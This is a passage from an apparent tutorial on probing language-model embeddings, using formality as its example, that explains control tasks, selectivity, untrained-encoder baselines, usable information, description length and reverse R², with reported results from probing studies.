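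High held-out accuracy does not show what regularity a probe has learned. For example, an encoder's embeddings might record only which words a sentence contains. From a few thousand labelled sentences, a probe could still learn that "regarding" is usually formal and "gonna" usually informal. Held-out accuracy would be high because the same words appear in the test sentences, even though the encoder never grouped words by formality. The probe would have memorised facts about words rather than about sentences, and testing it on new sentences made of familiar words cannot reveal this.

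### A control task for word vectors

Hewitt and Liang proposed to measure how well a probe can memorise facts of this kind. They worked with single words and used ELMo, an encoder from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on the sentence around it. The real task was to predict the part of speech of every word in a standard collection of parsed English sentences, using 45 tags such as singular noun, plural noun and adjective. They built the control task as follows:

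1. List every distinct word in the collection.
2. Draw a random tag for each distinct word, giving each tag about the same frequency as in the real task.
3. Relabel the training and test sentences with these tags. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, every occurrence of "run" is now an "adjective", whatever its role in the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels.
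5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Grammatical knowledge does not help the probe predict the random tags. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and have memorised that word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, so the best possible accuracy is the share of test words that did occur in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

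The accuracies below are in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. The large MLP probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe there, but it is 21.6 points better at learning arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors group words by part of speech, since it could have reached most of that accuracy by recognising words and memorising their usual tags. The linear probe's result is stronger evidence, though its 71.2% accuracy on random tags, with 45 possible tags, shows that it can memorise a lot too.

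Researchers still use this design. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word in a multilingual collection a random part of speech.

### Ways of limiting a probe

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make their probes more selective without losing accuracy on the real task. Reducing the hidden layer worked well, and ten units were enough for part-of-speech tagging, where researchers commonly used hundreds. Training on fewer sentences also helped with part-of-speech tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs. An L2 penalty worked too, but only at certain strengths, and there was no obvious way to identify them in advance.

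Dropout, the most popular method at the time, mostly failed to make probes more selective. It sets some of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at random in each training step. With 40% dropout, the large MLP probe's accuracy on random tags rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.4%. Stopping training early also made little difference for parts of speech. Both methods are meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises tags for words does well on both sets, so a small gap doesn't show that the probe is selective.

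The most selective probe is not always the best choice. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a simple probe reached 89.0% accuracy and an MLP probe 92.3%. The MLP probe scored 93.0% on the corresponding control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. With a stronger L2 penalty, its selectivity rose to 6.2 and its accuracy was still 1.5 points higher than the simple probe's. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo's vectors contain some information about grammatical structure that the simple probe cannot reach, which a researcher who rejected every MLP probe would miss.

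### Two layers in reverse order

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found that parts of speech were easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, but the selectivity scores point the other way:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
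| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

They suggest that probes rely partly on recognising individual words, which is easier in the first layer because it is closer to the input. If so, the first layer's 0.6-point lead reflects better access to the words rather than a better representation of parts of speech. The large MLP probe showed the same reversal, with selectivity rising from 4.5 in the first layer to 8.8 in the second.

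The second layer's advantage, however, comes entirely from the control task. Its accuracy is lower on the real tags, but it drops even more on the random ones. This is a good reason not to rank layers by small differences in accuracy, but a weaker reason to say that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

### Random labels for whole sentences

The control-task design fails for style probes because they read one vector per sentence. A word such as "run" occurs in both training and test sentences, so a probe can learn its random tag in training and apply it in testing. Whole sentences rarely repeat. If a researcher labels each sentence by coin toss, a probe can memorise the training labels, as Cover's formula predicts, but it can't use them to predict the test labels. Every probe then scores at chance on the test sentences, regardless of its capacity.

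Published results confirm this. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained an MLP probe to predict whether two countries share a border, with randomly permuted labels as the control. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are roughly the accuracy on the real labels minus 0.5. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which used artificial sequences of symbols, shuffling labels between whole sequences also left the control probes at their baseline.

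Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, come closer to style probing. They trained MLP probes on mean-pooled sentence embeddings to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "who" or "what" in seven languages. For comparison, they trained classifiers on TF-IDF vectors, which count the word pieces in a sentence and give more weight to rare ones. As a control, they also trained each system on three sets of shuffled labels. They define selectivity as the difference between real and control accuracy divided by control accuracy, so a score of 0.95 means that real accuracy is 95% higher than control accuracy, not 95 percentage points higher. The last column gives approximate control accuracies calculated from this ratio.

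| Language | Best TF-IDF accuracy (%) | Best probe accuracy (%) | Probe selectivity (ratio) | Implied control accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 | 0.20 | 71 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 | 0.95 | 50 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 | 0.89 | 50 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 50 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 | 1.07 | 40 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 | 0.53 | 50 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 | 0.95 | 50 |

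In five of the languages, control accuracy is at chance, so selectivity adds no information beyond the probe's accuracy. The Arabic and Japanese control accuracies are harder to explain, because shuffled labels should give about 50% there too. Small or uneven samples may be the cause. Japanese has the highest selectivity in the table mainly because its control accuracy is so low.

The TF-IDF column is more informative. Arabic can mark yes-or-no questions with a separate particle, and classifiers using word-piece counts identify these questions better than the probe does. In English the probe is almost 14 points ahead, so the embeddings must contain information that these classifiers could not get from the counts.

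Shuffled labels are still useful for catching mistakes. If a probe scores well above chance on them, something has probably leaked between the training and test sets, such as duplicate sentences. But they do not measure how much of the real task the probe could learn by itself. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a baseline from a control task, which they describe as assigning random labels to inputs. For sentences, that description omits the essential requirement that the labels depend on something that recurs across sentences.

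The same problem can arise with single words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used some tasks whose test data contained no word sequences from the training data. The control probes did worse on those tasks than predicting the average, which made selectivity higher than the real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, also tests its probe only on words absent from the training data and argues that control tasks do not apply in that case. The probe cannot succeed there by looking up familiar words, but it might still have learned some more general pattern by itself.

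### A control task for formality

A control task for sentences has to attach its random labels to a property that many sentences share, such as their topic, their source or their opening word. For a formality probe, the opening word is the easiest to use. The researcher lists all the opening words in the dataset, tosses a coin for each and relabels every sentence accordingly. If "could" comes up informal and "thanks" formal, four sentences might look like this:

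| Sentence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you confirm the time?" | formal | informal |
| "Could u grab me a coffee?" | informal | informal |
| "Thanks are due to all who contributed." | formal | formal |
| "Thanks a bunch!" | informal | formal |

The control labels do not depend on formality, but a probe can learn them if the embeddings reveal how a sentence begins. The researcher trains the probe on these labels with the same layer, pooling rule, penalty and train-test split as before. Suppose accuracy on the real formality labels is 85%. If accuracy on the control labels is 55%, the probe can make little use of opening words in these embeddings. If it is 82%, the probe could have learned which openings are usually formal, so other evidence is needed to show that the embeddings encode formality.

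Control accuracy has an upper limit here too. If 90% of the test sentences begin with a word that also began a training sentence, a probe that memorises every training label perfectly can get those right plus half of the rest, or 95% in total. If "I" begins a fifth of the sentences, one coin toss decides a fifth of the labels, which may leave the two labels far from balanced. The tosses may also happen to agree with the real labels, for instance by making both "dear" and "regarding" formal. The researcher should therefore repeat the procedure with new tosses, compare each run's accuracy with that of always guessing its majority label, and average the results.

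A topic control works the same way but conflicts with the usual advice to keep all sentences on one topic in the same set. If no topic occurs in both the training and the test set, the control probe can again only guess. The researcher has to split each topic between the two sets and retrain the real probe on that split too. Otherwise the two accuracies would come from different splits, and their difference would have no clear meaning.

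The number of groups also affects how easily a probe can memorise a control task. There are about a million ways to assign binary labels to 20 topics, and a linear probe on 768-dimensional vectors can fit all of them if each topic forms a tight cluster and the clusters are in general position. Random labels for several thousand opening words are much harder to memorise, so a selectivity of 20 points against a topic control is not comparable with 20 points against an opening-word control.

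### Two controls based on position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls around a recurring property that suited their data. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the vector of each token in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question at once. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

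Vectors from early in the reasoning were more often recovering than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out a vector's position and predicting whatever outcome was usual there. Each of the two controls tests this in a different way:

- The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label. Only a probe that can tell positions apart can learn these labels.
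- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but the labels no longer match individual vectors.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured selectivity as a difference in AUROC rather than accuracy. Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the results were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
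|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control is well above 0.5, so the vectors contain some information about position. The within-position control is lower, so the real success rates give a probe only a small advantage. Most of the probes' performance must come from differences between vectors at the same position. On the task where Qwen judged questions about causes, the real score was 0.524, close to chance, and selectivity against the origin control was slightly negative.

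The within-position control would suit formality well, with topics in place of positions. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sentences about business and sport, and 80% of the business sentences are formal but only 20% of the sports sentences are. A probe that detects only the topic can reach 80% accuracy by labelling every business sentence formal and every sports sentence informal. If the researcher shuffles the real labels within each topic, the control probe can learn only this rule. It would also reach about 80%, so a real accuracy of 85% would mean a selectivity of 5 points.

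Assigning a random label to each topic, as in the origin control, would be misleading here. If the embeddings reveal the topic perfectly, a probe can reach 100% on such labels even when topic and formality are unrelated in the dataset. Shuffling the formality labels within each topic measures how much topic helps a probe predict formality in this dataset.

Shuffling within groups also works when a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another. The arbitrary labels of an origin control have no meaning in the second dataset, so Mehrafarin and Konstas used only the within-position control when testing probes on new tasks. The control probes averaged 0.518 and 0.507 for the two models, and the real probes scored about 0.12 to 0.15 higher.

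### Can the encoder help with a random task?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* on GPT-2, a left-to-right model. If the encoder contributes nothing to the control task, control accuracy should be the same whichever encoder supplies the probe's input. They compared pretrained GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. They used a linear probe, an MLP probe, and a method that adds trained vectors to the start of GPT-2's input and has the model predict the tag. The table gives accuracies in percent.

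| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell sharply on the reset copy with all three methods, so the pre-trained vectors do help with the random task. The two ways of judging a method also rank the methods differently. Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity on the ordinary GPT-2, but the best by the other measure because it learns the least from the reset copy, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag.

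The objection is correct, but it matters less than it may seem to. GPT-2 cannot have learned which tag belongs to which word, because Li and colleagues assigned the tags at random. Pre-training can, however, supply a vector from which the word is easy to recognise, and the probe must recognise the word before it can recall the tag. Hewitt and Liang used the same fact to explain why ELMo's first layer makes memorising easier. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors.

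Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same vectors, because both work from the same information. Comparing encoders or layers is riskier, since selectivity can rise simply because an encoder makes words harder to recognise, as may have happened in ELMo's second layer. The effect of pre-training also varies. When *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* followed two models through pre-training, scores on the control tasks changed much less than scores on the real ones, so selectivity mostly rose and fell with accuracy and added little information.

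### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea behind the control task. The task gives each word the same tag everywhere, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb depending only on context. The ideal solution is to look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for unknown words, which requires no knowledge of language. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why that should be a virtue, since people also learn words by memorising them.

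They also dispute Hewitt and Liang's evidence that less selective probes are misleading. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining separate clues, the final "s" and the signs of a name, in a way that did not reflect ELMo's representation. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP probe made fewer errors overall, so researchers who want to know what the vectors contain should use the more accurate probe.

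The two sides are partly answering different questions. A probe that memorises well is useful for finding out whether formality can be decoded at all, but its high accuracy is poor evidence that formality is easy to decode. Hewitt and Liang asked for both high accuracy and high selectivity, so a probe that is selective only because it learns badly does not meet their standard.

The objection is especially strong for style, because much of formality depends on word choice. English learners have to memorise that "commence" is more formal than "start". A probe too limited to learn such facts might look highly selective and still miss much of what makes a sentence formal.

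## Untrained encoders, information theory and description length

Selectivity concerns how much a probe can learn by itself and does not show what the encoder's training contributed. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the encoder's architecture, replacing its trained weights with random ones and fitting the same kind of probe to the new vectors. If the probe predicts formality just as well from the untrained encoder, the result is not due to pre-training.

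### The same encoder with random weights

An untrained encoder still computes its vectors from the sentence. Its random weights transform every sentence in the same way, so a probe can learn to extract information from the vectors. An untrained encoder is therefore a much stronger baseline than vectors unrelated to the text. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) trained probes on purely random vectors for the ten tasks from 2018. Those probes could learn only how common each label was, and their AUROC was about 0.50 on every task.

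Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that the gap between trained and untrained encoders depends heavily on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. Their encoders were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their MLP probes predicted 45 parts of speech and 1,327 finer tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table shows accuracies in percent. The trained encoder is the best in the study, a pair of language models trained on 63 million sentences, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The "usual tag" method ignores context and assigns each word the tag it had most often in the training data.

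| Task | Share of probe training data | Usual tag | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Finer tags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Finer tags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Finer tags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained encoder is only 3.1 points behind the trained one on part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20.3 points, and the untrained encoder does worse than guessing each word's most common tag.

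Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. To check this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a token's vector, and the probes were more accurate on untrained encoders than on any trained one. Random weights preserve the identity of neighbouring words well but do not group them by grammar, so the probe has to learn the grouping from labels, which takes many examples.

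Untrained encoders also do well on whole sentences. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed pre-trained word vectors into random networks and trained a logistic regression on the resulting sentence embeddings. One of their tasks was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative:

| Sentence embedding | Entries | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 80.0 |
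| Word vectors multiplied by a random matrix, then pooled | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Random recurrent network | 4,096 | 83.0 |
| SkipThought, trained for about a month | 4,800 | 82.9 |
| InferSent, trained on labelled sentence pairs (three versions) | 4,096 | 83.5–84.6 |

The random matrix contains no knowledge of sentiment, yet accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the embeddings grew from 300 to 4,096 dimensions. Wieting and Kiela conclude that a trained encoder should be compared with a random one of the same size.

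Their random encoders used pre-trained word vectors, so the gap of at most 1.6 points between InferSent and the best random network measures only what training added beyond those vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on a newer model, with probes that predicted the locations of places from their names. The test kept the model's input embeddings and randomised all the later layers, 100 times. At the last layer, the probes still accounted for about 38% of the variation in location (an R² of 0.38). The trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above these random versions.

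*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses another mixture, in which the layers stay random while the token embeddings are trained on the task. It counts information as "emergent" from pre-training only if the trained model beats this baseline. For formality, the choice of what to randomise matters a great deal. A baseline that keeps the trained word embeddings may already separate "commence" from "start", so the gap between it and the trained model shows what the encoder does with whole sentences. Randomising everything measures the full effect of pre-training, including what the word embeddings learned.

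### Why a vector holds no more than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues argue that trained and untrained encoders cannot differ in how much information they hold, if "information" has its usual mathematical meaning. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the encoder's output for it and *T* its label. The mutual information between label and output is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the vector is known. For two equally common labels, it is 1 bit. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. If the vector fully determines whether a sentence is formal, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if the vector contains no information about formality, it is 0.

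The argument has three steps:

1. The encoder computes *R* from *S* alone. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on *S* can add information about *T*, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Suppose the encoder never gives two sentences the same output. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the output to the sentence. *S* is now something that can be computed from *R*, and the same theorem gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
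3. Both inequalities can hold only if I(T; R) = I(T; S).

An encoder that gives every sentence a different representation therefore holds exactly as much information about formality as the sentence does. This assumption is mild for token vectors with continuous entries, because it is practically impossible for two sentences to get exactly the same vectors. It can fail after pooling, for instance when averaging fixed word vectors discards word order. But an encoder with random weights can satisfy the assumption as easily as a trained one, and then both hold the same amount of information about formality.

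Pimentel and colleagues also prefer accurate probes to selective ones, because a more accurate probe gives a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. A probe's average loss, in bits, is never lower than the true H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is never higher than the mutual information.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show the limits of this approach. They trained deep MLP probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In English, BERT reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. But BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues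 blame the training data, which is too limited for a probe to learn to recover everything the vector determines. They conclude that researchers need a precise definition of how easily information can be extracted.

### Counting only the information a probe can use

One answer is to limit who is doing the reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. Mathematically it contains the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal them, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

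I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve with the vector, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. If *V* contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, the data-processing inequality no longer holds and computation can create usable information, as decoding the message does. An encoder may do the same for formality.

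In the earlier example that required hidden units, formal sentences are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and informal ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The position determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than give every sentence a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. An MLP probe can get arbitrarily close to the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also distinguishes total from usable information for properties that a representation encodes nonlinearly.

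Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply the theory to probes and reject the idea that probing should estimate mutual information. They point out that giving each sentence its own serial number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does. They treat the choice of linear probes as a hypothesis about the form in which the encoder makes a property available.

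They also improve the usual comparison with a baseline. Researchers commonly subtract the score of a probe on fixed word vectors from the score of a probe on the encoder's vectors. This can be unfair to an encoder whose vectors contain only what the words leave open. Such an encoder could lose to the word vectors even though it adds something they lack. Conditional probing gives the word vectors *B* to both probes:

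Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The first probe takes the word vectors concatenated with the encoder's vectors as input, and the second takes the same input with the encoder's vectors replaced by zeros. The difference between their results is what the encoder adds.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit ELMo's two layers, which had ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and selectivity. On a set of 17 parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which narrowed the gap from 0.04 bits to 0.02. For sentiment the results barely changed, from 0.18 and 0.13 bits by subtraction to 0.17 and 0.13 by conditional probing.

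Usable information is defined for a probe that has found its best weights, however many labelled sentences that took. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise the original argument to account for the amount of data. They treat ease of extraction as a learning curve, which shows how much information a learner with no prior knowledge of the task can get from the vectors after seeing *N* labelled examples. The curve starts at 0 and can then become negative, because a learner with little data may overfit. With very few examples, a learner using BERT's vectors did worse than one that only counted how common each label was. As *N* grows, the curve approaches the usable information, or the full mutual information if the correct rule is among those the learner can represent.

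### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) turn the learning curve into a single number. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and labels of *n* sentences, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the probe's usual logarithmic loss measured in bits.

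Bob does not have a trained probe, and sending one would cost bits too. Online coding gets around this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. They divide the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, where t_S = *n*. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. They start from the same random weights and follow the same procedure, so they get identical probes.
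3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on the longer list and continue until Bob has every label.

The total is the description length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, half formal and half informal, and the blocks end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. One probe is trained on embeddings from a pre-trained encoder and the other on embeddings from an untrained one. After training on all 1,000 labels, both classify 90% of a separate test set correctly, so final accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but their accuracy rose at different rates as labels were added. For simplicity, assume that a probe with an accuracy of 85% always assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label it predicts. Encoding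 a label then takes 0.23 bits if the prediction is right and 2.74 bits if it is wrong, or 0.61 bits on average.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has seen | Pre-trained: accuracy | Pre-trained: bits | Untrained: accuracy | Untrained: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | none | – | 125.0 | – | 125.0 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 85% | 76.2 | 60% | 121.4 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 88% | 132.3 | 70% | 220.3 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 90% | 234.5 | 80% | 361.0 |
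| Total | | | 568 | | 828 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits. The pre-trained encoder reduces this by 432 bits and the untrained one by 172. If Bob had the final probe from the start, the labels would take 469 bits with either encoder. Voita and Titov interpret the bits beyond 469 as those needed to describe the probe itself, which are 99 for the pre-trained encoder and 359 for the untrained one.

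They also tried a second method, the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, and training removes hidden units whose weights would take more bits than they save in encoding the labels. The two codes agreed closely.

Their main test repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a large MLP probe. Code lengths come from the online code and are in thousands of bits.

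| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but learning the random tags took so many examples that their code was much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With the variational code, the probe for the random tags also ended up larger. Hidden layers started with 1,000 units each, and training kept 33 to 75 per layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

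Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word embeddings were random. On a different part-of-speech dataset, probes on the first layer differed by only about two points in accuracy (97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one), but encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one. This agrees with what Zhang and Bowman found by reducing the training data, but measuring description length doesn't require choosing the right amount of data.

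Description length and accuracy both rank ELMo's first layer above its second, but selectivity does not. If words are easier to recognise in the first layer, a probe can learn their usual tags from fewer examples, which shortens the code. Selectivity subtracts that advantage. Hewitt and colleagues say that description length can be combined with conditional probing, and this combination would show what the encoder adds to the words better than description length alone. They also note that description length still requires choosing a kind of probe.

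*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the online code to demographic information in text representations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version of the code that updates the probe on ten examples at a time.

### Random features and reverse prediction

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random encoders do so well and propose a test in the opposite direction. A random feature is a number computed from the input with randomly drawn settings, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum. Many smooth properties *z* can be written as an average over all possible random features ψ, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

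z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ_ω(x)

Here ω stands for the random settings. An encoder with *d* random features has a sample of *d* settings. A linear probe can give the *i*-th feature the weight β(ωᵢ)/d. The probe's output is then an average over the sample, which approximates the average over all features as a poll approximates the opinion of a population. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where *K* limits the size of a feature and *R* measures how large the weights have to be. Doubling the number of features halves this limit. With enough features, a linear probe can recover the property from an encoder that has learned nothing about it. The result guarantees only that good weights exist, and finding them may take a lot of labelled data.

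A property can therefore be perfectly decodable while making up a tiny part of the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues test for this by predicting the vector f(x) from the property, instead of the property from the vector:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

E is the average over inputs, and *W* and μ are the weights and constant that best predict the vectors. The result is the share of the vectors' total variation that a linear prediction from the property can explain.

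For the four sentences with embeddings (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), predicting the embedding from style gives (2, 0) for the formal pair and (−2, 0) for the informal pair. The average squared error is 2 and the total variance is 6, so R²_rev = 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Formality explains two thirds of the variation, and content explains the rest. The value could be far lower in a space with 768 dimensions. If one entry recorded formality exactly and the other 767 were unrelated to it but varied just as much, a linear probe would predict formality perfectly, but R²_rev would be 1/768, or about 0.001.

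A single property can explain no more variation than lies along the direction in which the vectors vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues use this limit when they compare encoders. In the four-sentence example the limit is 0.87, so formality reaches 76% of it.

They first tried the test in a simulation with two known properties. They passed these through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small network, which was either random or trained so that a linear readout could recover the two properties. The random network's ordinary R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100, but its reverse R² levelled off at about 0.2. At a width of 1,024, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without it, although its ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases. Training to make a property decodable therefore does not guarantee that the property dominates the vectors.

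All the pre-trained models they tested were vision models. On artificial scenes with twelve object positions, linear probes on DINOv3, an image encoder with 768-entry vectors, averaged an R² of 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned penalty, so random features of this size were still clearly worse than trained ones. The reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained copy. On two other image collections, however, the pre-trained encoder had the higher ordinary R² but the lower reverse R², so the method does not always favour the encoder whose vectors give more accurate probes.

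Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work. In related work, Shen and colleagues predict a model's vectors from several kinds of features at once. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, speech sounds were decodable but contributed almost nothing to predicting the vectors. A second experiment includes text models and compares how much syntax and individual words contribute.

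*World Properties without World Models* (2026) comes closer to a reverse test on text. Probes on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B predicted when historical figures had died, with R² values of 0.70 and 0.78. The study then removed everything linearly predictable from each person's century from the models' vectors. This removed less than 4% of the variance, so the reverse R² for century was below 0.04. Yet the probes' R² dropped to 0.01 or less, which means that nearly all the information they had used was in that small part of the vectors.

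None of these tests concerns style. A low reverse R² would be unsurprising for formality, because an encoder also has to represent what each sentence is about. The measure relies on linear prediction, so it can also miss a property that the vectors encode along a curve.

### Applying the measures to formality

Someone probing for formality could compute most of these measures from the same labelled sentences, with the following interpretations:

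| Measure | What it would show about formality |
|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with an untrained encoder | Whether pre-training made formality easier to predict for this probe, with this amount of labelled data |
| Mutual information | How far the sentence itself determines the label, which is the same for every encoder that loses nothing |
| Linearly usable information | How many bits per sentence a linear probe can get at best, given enough labels |
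| Conditional probing on word vectors | What the encoder adds to the formality of the individual words |
| Description length | How quickly a probe learns to recognise formal sentences as labels accumulate |
| Reverse R² | How much of the difference between embeddings goes along with formality |

Description length and the comparison with an untrained encoder are the most useful starting points, because they need only standard probes and directly test what pre-training contributed. Reverse R² is worth adding to support a claim that formality is a major dimension of the embeddings. If most of the formal sentences are about business, though, an encoder that represents topic well can get good scores on every measure in the table.

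## Telling style apart from topic and wording

A probe learns whatever helps it predict the labels. If the formal sentences in a dataset are longer than the informal ones, or mostly about business, a probe can score well by detecting length or business. Testing the probe on new sentences from the same dataset does not reveal this, because those sentences follow the same pattern.

### Topic, length, punctuation and single words

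Topic can mislead a probe because it can change along with style. *Does It Capture STEL?* gives the example of a job interview, where people talk more formally than in a bar and about different things.

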